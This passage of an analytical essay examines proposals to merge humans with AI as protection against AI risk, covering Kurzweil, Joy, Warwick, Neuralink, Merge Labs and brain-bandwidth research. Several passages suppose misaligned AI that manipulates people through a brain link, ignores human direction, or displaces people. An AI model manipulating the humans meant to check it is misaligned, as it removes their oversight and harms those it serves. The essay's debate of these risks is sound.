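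The brain forecast matters most for merger. Kurzweil put the brain at 20 million billion calculations per second. In 2019 a graphics card costing about $1,000 could do roughly 13 trillion, some 1,500 times too few. That is about ten doublings short, roughly the shortfall expected if speed had doubled every two years instead of every year. By Moravec's estimate of ten trillion, the same card had already matched the brain.

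Kurzweil forecast that in 2029 high-bandwidth connections to the brain would be "perfected", implants to improve memory and reasoning would be coming onto the market, and most people would accept machines' claims to be conscious. He expected no clear distinction between humans and computers by 2099, when people without implants would be unable to converse meaningfully with people who had them.

He described the mechanism most fully in two later books, *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). Tiny robots would travel through the brain's capillaries, exchange signals with neurons and connect them wirelessly to computers outside the body. Kurzweil sees the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, as a hierarchy in which higher levels recognise more abstract patterns. The outside computers would add further levels, and a person would experience their work as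 ordinary thought. In the 2024 book he expected human-level AI by 2029, the brain connection in the 2030s, and a singularity by 2045 in which people have expanded their intelligence a millionfold. In a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in October 2025, he still expected the connection in the 2030s.

Kurzweil's predicted date for AI has held steady, while his date for connecting people to it has slipped. No one has put the robots meant to make that connection into a human brain. The implants now in trials, including those from Elon Musk's Neuralink, use electrodes and are meant for patients. Kurzweil can reply that advanced AI will speed up the invention of the robots. But separate superhuman machines might then come first, and people would have to trust those machines to design something for their brains. Vinge's doubts about adding a fast channel to an adult brain also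 apply to Kurzweil's plan.

Vinge's influence on Kurzweil is documented. The reading list in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* includes Vinge's essay, with his name misspelled as "Vigne", and a website of Kurzweil's writings republished the essay under the title *What is the Singularity?* The list also includes Good's article and Moravec's *Mind Children*. It omits Rorvik, Clynes, Kline, Halacy and Delgado, so it gives no sign that Kurzweil drew on the cyborg writing of the 1960s and early 1970s. The book's endnotes or Kurzweil's other books could still mention Rorvik.

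### Joy's objection

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, met Kurzweil in a hotel bar in 1998 and received part of the unpublished book. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) wrote that he was most troubled by a prediction Kurzweil had quoted, that people would let machines make more and more decisions because the machines' decisions were better, until switching the machines off "would amount to suicide". On the next page Joy learned that the passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people, but he still thought the argument had merit.

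Joy doubted that people who downloaded themselves into machines would still be themselves, or even human. "On this path our humanity may well be lost," he wrote. The computer designer Danny Hillis told him that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. Hillis may be right, but people can also get used to a loss, so his prediction does not resolve Joy's doubt.

Joy's wider fear was of things that copy themselves, because an engineered germ or a tiny robot could multiply, while a bomb explodes only once. Small groups might be able to make them with knowledge alone, without the rare materials that nuclear weapons require. He proposed "relinquishment", which meant giving up the most dangerous technologies and limiting the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge. His precedent was the United States' unilateral decision to abandon biological weapons, followed by an international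 treaty in 1972. The precedent is mixed, since the Soviet Union signed the treaty and secretly kept making such weapons on a large scale. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000) accused Joy of ignoring earlier thinking about these technologies. Joy had already complained of people who told him that his worries were nothing new, as if knowing about a danger were enough.

Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, agreed that the dangers were real and the technologies feasible. He said sceptics wrongly assumed that progress would continue at its present rate, when that rate was doubling about every decade. He calculated that the twenty-first century would therefore bring about 20,000 years of progress at the current rate. The sum works if each decade is counted at the rate it ends with, since 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) is about 20,000. But progress in general, unlike computing speed,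 has no unit that would make such a sum meaningful.

Kurzweil rejected Joy's remedy because banning whole fields would drive them underground, where only the least responsible people would have the expertise. A ban would also mean abandoning treatments for cancer and other diseases. He favoured "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a rule against building devices that can reproduce in a natural environment. Another safeguard would make tiny robots fetch the code for copying themselves from a secure central server. He took some comfort from the example of computer viruses, whose harm he put at less than a thousandth of the benefit from computers and networks.

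Kurzweil's answer is reasonable for self-copying devices, and the Soviet programme supports his point about secrecy. His answer is much weaker for intelligent machines. He mentioned Joy's fear that robots cleverer than people might not stay friendly, but his specific safeguards were for devices that replicate. People have contained computer viruses partly because the defenders are at least as clever as the viruses. Kurzweil also did not answer Joy's worry about losing one's humanity by merging with machines.

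### Warwick's implant

Two months before Joy's article appeared in *Wired*, the magazine's cover showed Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading. Joy saw the cover as an early sign of people replacing themselves with machines. Warwick expected machines to become more intelligent than people and eventually to dominate them. He proposed that people become cyborgs and share the machines' abilities, and he thought that those who refused would become a kind of subspecies. In 1998 he had carried a chip in his arm for nine days so that a building could recognise him, open doors and switch on lights.

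On 14 March 2002, surgeons in Oxford implanted an array of 100 electrodes in the median nerve of Warwick's left arm. Wires through his skin connected it to external equipment. The electrodes picked up nerve signals when he moved his hand, and could also stimulate the nerve to produce a sensation. Warwick and his colleagues described the results in *The Application of Implant Technology for Cybernetic Systems* (2003). While blindfolded, he used the implant to control an artificial hand, and feedback from sensors in its fingers helped him apply a suitable force to an object. He also used the implant to steer an electric wheelchair and, from New York, to operate the hand in Reading over the internet. In a separate test, his wife Irena had electrodes placed in a nerve in her arm, and the two exchanged simple pulses.

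Surgeons removed the array after 96 days because the connection through the skin was wearing out. Warwick had no infection, kept the feeling and movement in his hand, and showed no measurable lasting damage. The only subject was a healthy volunteer who was also the lead researcher, so the experiment provided little evidence about how safe the procedure would be for other people. It did show that signals could pass both ways between a person's nerves and a machine for about three months.

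But the connection was to Warwick's arm, and the experiment did not make him more intelligent. A joystick could have steered the wheelchair without surgery, and Bernal had earlier objected to surgery on the same grounds. An implant would support Warwick's argument about obsolescence only if it gave its user a mental ability that the same computer could not provide through a screen and keyboard.

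## Merging with AI as a response to AI risk, 2016 to December 2026

Since 2016 two leaders of AI companies have made a case like Kevin Warwick's and put money behind it. Elon Musk runs Tesla and SpaceX, and Sam Altman runs OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Both have presented merger as a way for people to keep a place in a world with superintelligence. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. AI will surpass people in nearly every ability.
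2. People who stay separate from it will then lose their influence over what happens.
3. A fast enough link between brains and AI would keep people inside the system that makes the decisions.
4. So people should build the link.

Supporters also have to assume that the link will be ready before the AI is, and that no easier protection exists.

### Musk's and Altman's reasons

Musk founded Neuralink, which makes brain implants, in 2016. An unofficial wiki, muskwiki, traces his reasoning to an interview that year in which he described people as limited by bandwidth, the amount of information they can send or receive each second. In a long 2024 conversation, recorded in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, he said Neuralink's long-term aim was to improve "AI human symbiosis" by speeding up communication. He said an AI might communicate at trillions of bits per second, while a person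 averages less than one bit per second over a whole day. Even a benign AI might get bored waiting for someone to finish a sentence, he said, and he compared this to a person talking to a tree.

He used the comparison again in September 2026, in an interview with Chinese state television. According to 每经网's *下一个10年押注人类带宽 马斯克布局生物增强* (2026), a Chinese business news report, he put peak human output at about 100 bits per second and said any technology that raised it would improve alignment between people and machines.

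Altman was more concerned with rivalry. In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, he wrote that if two species both want to dominate the planet, they will come into conflict, because only one can. He thought a merge was "probably our best-case scenario", since it would put everyone on one team. Otherwise, people might serve as a "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade into a side branch of evolution. A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main software and is then no longer needed.

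Musk had long used the phrase "biological bootloader" as a warning. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence Could Mean Success* (2026) reported that he recast it in October 2026, when he suggested that humanity could count it as a success if superintelligence spread beyond Earth. By that measure, humanity could succeed without merging with AI, which leaves little purpose for Neuralink's long-term aim.

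Altman used "merge" loosely, to cover both electrodes in the brain and everyone becoming "really close friends with a chatbot". He thought the process had already begun. TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon* quotes him writing in 2025 that "the merge happens slowly".

He also co-founded Merge Labs, which raised $252 million from OpenAI, Bain Capital, the games executive Gabe Newell and others, according to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans*. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* describes the company's mission as bridging biological and artificial intelligence "to maximize human ability, agency, and experience". OpenAI expects brain interfaces to give anyone a natural way to use AI. As a company that sells AI, it would benefit from that even if merging protected nobody from AI risk.

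### The implants in late 2026

Neuralink's surgical robot sews fine threads carrying electrodes into the part of the brain that controls movement. Software uses the signals to work out which movement the person intends, then moves a cursor. The first recipient, Noland Arbaugh, received the implant in January 2024. An accident had paralysed him from the neck down. *The Merge*, Vance's profile in *Life* magazine, describes how he had been using a computer by tapping the screen with a stick held in his mouth.

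On 25 November 2026, Neuralink announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved a pivotal trial, a late-stage study that can support an application to sell a device. People with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles, may be eligible. More than 30 people had taken part in Neuralink's studies by then, including people with ALS and people with spinal cord injuries. As Silverman pointed out in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, the implant is still experimental, and Neuralink did not announce how many people the trial would include or when it would end.

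Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) relayed Neuralink's own speed figures in January, and they are impressive for patients. Several participants had exceeded the 8 to 10 bits per second that able-bodied people achieve with a mouse. The usual cursor test lights up one square in a grid of *N* squares and scores log<sub>2</sub>(*N* − 1) bits for each correct click, after subtracting incorrect clicks. On a grid of 1,025 squares, one correct click per second would score 10 bits per second. Other participants typed up to 40 words per minute by imagining finger movements, and Neuralink is aiming for 140 words per minute with an implant that decodes speech. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* reports that a different implant let two paralysed people type at up to 22 words per minute.

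Merge Labs is much further behind and was still in early research when it announced its funding, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman raises $252 million for brain computer interface venture*. It wants to avoid Neuralink's kind of surgery. eWeek's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Bets on Mind-Reading Tech* describes a reported plan to detect brain activity with sound waves and magnetic fields, perhaps after adding genes that make cells respond to ultrasound.

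No healthy person is known to have become more intelligent through an implant. In 2017 Musk expected people without disabilities to be using brain implants within eight to ten years, or by 2027 at the latest. MIT Technology Review's *With Neuralink, Elon Musk Promises Human-to-Human Telepathy. Don't Believe It* called this unrealistic. Its reporters knew of only one healthy person who had received a brain implant, a scientist who experimented on himself and suffered life-threatening complications. Musk told Fridman that augmenting healthy people should perhaps wait until thousands of patients had used the device for years at minimal risk. Neuralink, with about 30 participants, is far from meeting that condition.

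### Whether the limit is in the cable

Musk's argument assumes that people have far more to communicate than their mouths and fingers can carry. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, concluded from decades of measurements that they do not. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, began with an expert typist who copies 120 words per minute. English is so predictable that each character adds only about one bit, the information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. At five characters per word, that gives:

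2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

Finger speed might limit the rate, so Zheng and Meister also looked at tasks that separate taking in information from acting on it. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 4.3 × 10<sup>19</sup> possible arrangements, so specifying one takes 65 bits. In one record solve, the competitor studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, taking in about 12 bits per second.

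Ten bits per second is a rough figure, and some tasks are faster, such as reading English at 28 to 45 bits per second. But the light-sensitive cells of one eye can transmit more than a billion bits per second, so raising the estimate fivefold hardly changes the contrast. Zheng and Meister use the term "the Musk illusion" for people's feeling that they are richer inside than they can express. They think people feel this way because they could do any of about a thousand things in the next second, and mistake this for being able to do them all at once. They suggested that Musk use a telephone, because they predicted that his brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second.

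Their typing calculation also puts the implants' speeds on a common scale. The average typing speed below is from Zimmer (2024) in The New York Times.

| Person or device | Words per minute | Bits per second, at one bit per character |
|---|---|---|
| Paralysed people typing with the implant that Scientific American covered | 22 | 1.8 |
| Neuralink participants typing | 40 | 3.3 |
| Average typist | 51 | 4.3 |
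| Speech implant cited by Zheng and Meister | 62 | 5.2 |
| Expert typist | 120 | 10 |
| Neuralink's goal for speech | 140 | 11.7 |
| Recommended speed for spoken instruction | 160 | 13.3 |

Even Neuralink's target speed is slower than a clear lecture. Reaching it would be an enormous gain for someone who can't speak, but it wouldn't give anyone else a new ability.

Some neuroscientists dispute the figure of 10 bits per second. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), Sauerbrei and Pruszynski objected that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which carries far more information. Their objection matters for robotic limbs, but it does less to support merging with AI as protection, because deciding what an AI should be allowed to do requires deliberate thought.

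A better objection is that all these measurements come from people using natural senses and muscles. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, acknowledges that a faster inner stream of plans or meanings could exist, and that only experiments can settle how fast it is. But he doubts that adding electrodes would speed up communication in proportion. He distinguishes the signals an interface can record, the brain states a computer can decode from them, and the information a person can actually use or confirm. Recording more signals can reduce errors and save effort, but the person still has to form the next thought and decide whether to express it. Paradromics, another implant maker, advertises a device that carries more than 200 bits per second. Yet its chief executive, Angle, in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, puts the bottleneck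 in human perception and behaviour below 50 bits per second. His estimate is more persuasive because he has a commercial interest in a higher number.

Musk replies that people spend much of their mental effort compressing ideas into words, which listeners then unpack. A direct link might skip both steps. He also noted that people learn to follow recordings at double speed. Doubling the speed of the lecture in the table gives about 27 bits per second, still within the range Zheng and Meister found. Skipping words would be a bigger change, but it would work only if ideas exist in a form that another brain or a computer can read.

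In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that brain implants probably would not make people much more intelligent. Computers share standard formats, but each brain develops its own way of representing ideas, so a thought can't just be copied from one brain to another. He also noted that the eye already sends the brain nearly ten million bits per second, and that much of the brain is devoted to interpreting them. More data would not make anyone think faster unless the rest of the brain improved too, and an implant that achieved that would in effect be an artificial general intelligence.

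Bostrom's medical doubts have held up less well. He listed infection, bleeding, displaced electrodes and mental decline as reasons to expect little use of implants for enhancement. Surgeons have since put wireless devices into dozens of patients, who use them at home. Displacement did turn out to be a problem for Arbaugh, when threads pulled back from his brain tissue after his operation. Musk said that only 10 or 15 per cent of the electrodes were working, but Arbaugh could still control a cursor well. The risks look more manageable than they did in 2014, at least for people with a lot to gain, but Bostrom's doubt about what a healthy person would gain still stands.

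The numbers in Musk's own comparison also weaken his case. He told Fridman that Neuralink might reach a million bits per second in about five years, or around 2029. Starting from 10 bits per second in December 2026, the rate would have to double roughly every two months. Even then, an AI communicating at a trillion bits per second would be a million times faster than the person, who would still be like a tree in Musk's comparison.

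### Influence, alignment and the slow human part

People don't always need speed to have influence. A judge can settle a large company's future with one word because others have agreed to obey the ruling. A few typed sentences may be enough to direct an AI that reliably does what people want, and sending them faster won't make an unreliable one obey. An AI that ignores people because they bore it has an alignment problem, even in what Musk called the benign scenario.

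Musk described the cortex, the thinking part of the brain, as much smarter than the older structures that produce appetites and emotions, yet largely in their service. He suggested that AI might become a further layer that serves both, with people as its "source of will". But evolution shaped the cortex together with those older structures over millions of years. AI developers have no comparable process for tying a machine's motives to its owner's, and connecting the machine to the owner's brain does not provide one.

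A stronger argument for speed is that people can't supervise a system that acts faster than they can read, and an instruction is of little use if nobody can check how the AI carried it out. A link that helped people understand more of what an AI was doing would therefore be useful. But Zheng and Meister found that understanding itself is slow, so summaries on a screen may help as much as an implant. Either way, the person has to trust whatever produces the summary.

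A faster link might also give an AI more information about what people want. Jiang notes that interfaces may detect an emotion, a word someone has decided not to say, or an action someone has prepared and then cancelled. A helpful AI could learn from these. But having this information would not make an AI helpful, and it would help a hostile one manipulate people. Jiang proposes that people select and confirm what the interface transmits, which would protect them but slow the link.

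The danger grows if the link can write to the brain as well as read from it, because a misaligned AI could then influence the judgment that was supposed to keep it in check. Delgado's transmitter raised the same question of who controls the device, but the controller might now be more intelligent than the patient. Altman's essay supplies evidence for the worry. He wrote that, with social media on a phone, he already had "a very hard time resisting what the algorithms want me to do".

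Supporters can answer that engineers could make an interface that only reads brain activity, or give it an off switch that no software can override. Neuralink's present implants mainly read, though its planned device for blind people would stimulate the brain. These precautions make sense, but they work by keeping the person and the AI apart. Altman would reply that joining them removes the conflict, because everyone on the team would care about one another. He did not explain why a connection would produce that care. People don't need to connect to an AI for protection if it already cares about them, though they could do so safely. If it doesn't care about them, connecting gives it another way to influence them.

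Even with a friendly AI, the person might become the slow part of the merged system. Zheng and Meister expect that people will eventually have to stay off roads built for machines. They also mention that when programs play the video game StarCraft against people, organisers limit how fast the programs may act. Nobody would impose such a limit on a rival company or army. A merged system that waited for its human half would lose to one that didn't, so its owners would have a reason to ask the human less and less, as happened to the human partners in chess teams.

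Musk's idea of people as the source of will is probably the best available reply, since a person can set a goal without being quick and leave the machine to carry it out. But communicating a goal takes very few bits, which a person can enter with a keyboard. The reply therefore keeps a role for people but removes most of the reason for the implant.

### Whether the person would survive

The philosopher Susan Schneider asked in *Artificial You* (2019) whether someone who chose to merge would survive to enjoy it. She imagined a customer who keeps buying brain enhancements, such as a chip for superb arithmetic. If a person is a particular living brain, replacing enough of it with chips ends that person's life. If a person is a pattern of thought and memory, as Moravec believed, a large enough change to the pattern might also end that person's life. People who hold this view therefore need to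 say how much change a person can survive. The two-copies objection is another reason to doubt their view.

Like Searle, Schneider doubted that a working replacement for the brain would necessarily be conscious. She advised caution until it is known whether merging kills people, because a mistake would be fatal and might go unnoticed.

Supporters can reply that people already survive great changes. Adults share few thoughts with the children they once were, yet most of us don't regard growing up as dying. Gradual enhancement might be similar. Arbaugh's implant also doesn't replace his brain, and few would doubt that he is the same man. I would grant both points for modest devices.

 

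Those replies fit modest devices much better than the deep merger that the safety argument needs. A shallow link leaves the person intact but offers little protection. To keep pace with a superintelligence, a person would have to do nearly all of their thinking outside the brain, as Kurzweil hopes people will. The original brain would then contribute very little, and the result, though powerful, might no longer be that person.

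Critics have raised the same doubt about the species. Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* objects that humanity would disappear even in the outcome Altman considers good. In May 2026 Altman wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people", not entities to replace them. The Nation (2026) contrasted this statement with his 2017 essay. The two are compatible if merged people still count as people. But in that essay he also called humans the first species to design its own descendants, and people can have worthy descendants without surviving themselves.

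### Halting AI first

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute agree with Musk and Altman that AI could far surpass people, but they call for an international ban on building superintelligence, with monitoring of the advanced chips needed to build it. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers grow AI systems through training and cannot choose what the systems will end up wanting, so a superintelligence built this way would probably want things that leave no room for people. They suggest using the time gained by a ban to raise human intelligence by biological means, so that smarter researchers might eventually solve alignment.

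This is a form of Vinge's intelligence amplification that keeps AI out of the brain. The enhanced researchers would have no brain link for a misaligned system to exploit, and they would not need to match a machine's speed, because no superhuman machine would exist yet. They could still misuse their abilities, as Vinge feared. The plan is also slow. If it relied on choosing or editing embryos, the first researchers would take about twenty years to grow up, and governments would have to keep the ban in place that whole time.

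Some supporters of merger doubt that governments could or should do this. *Humanity's Next Leap*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, warns that strict limits would require unprecedented government surveillance and coercion. It predicts that society will "roll the dice" instead, and that people will need a faster fusion with machines to keep their grasp on the world. The need for surveillance and coercion is a serious objection to a ban, but it doesn't make the implants arrive any sooner. Neuralink has only just received permission to begin its pivotal trial, so anyone who expects superintelligence within a few years and is counting on merger for protection also has a reason to want a delay.
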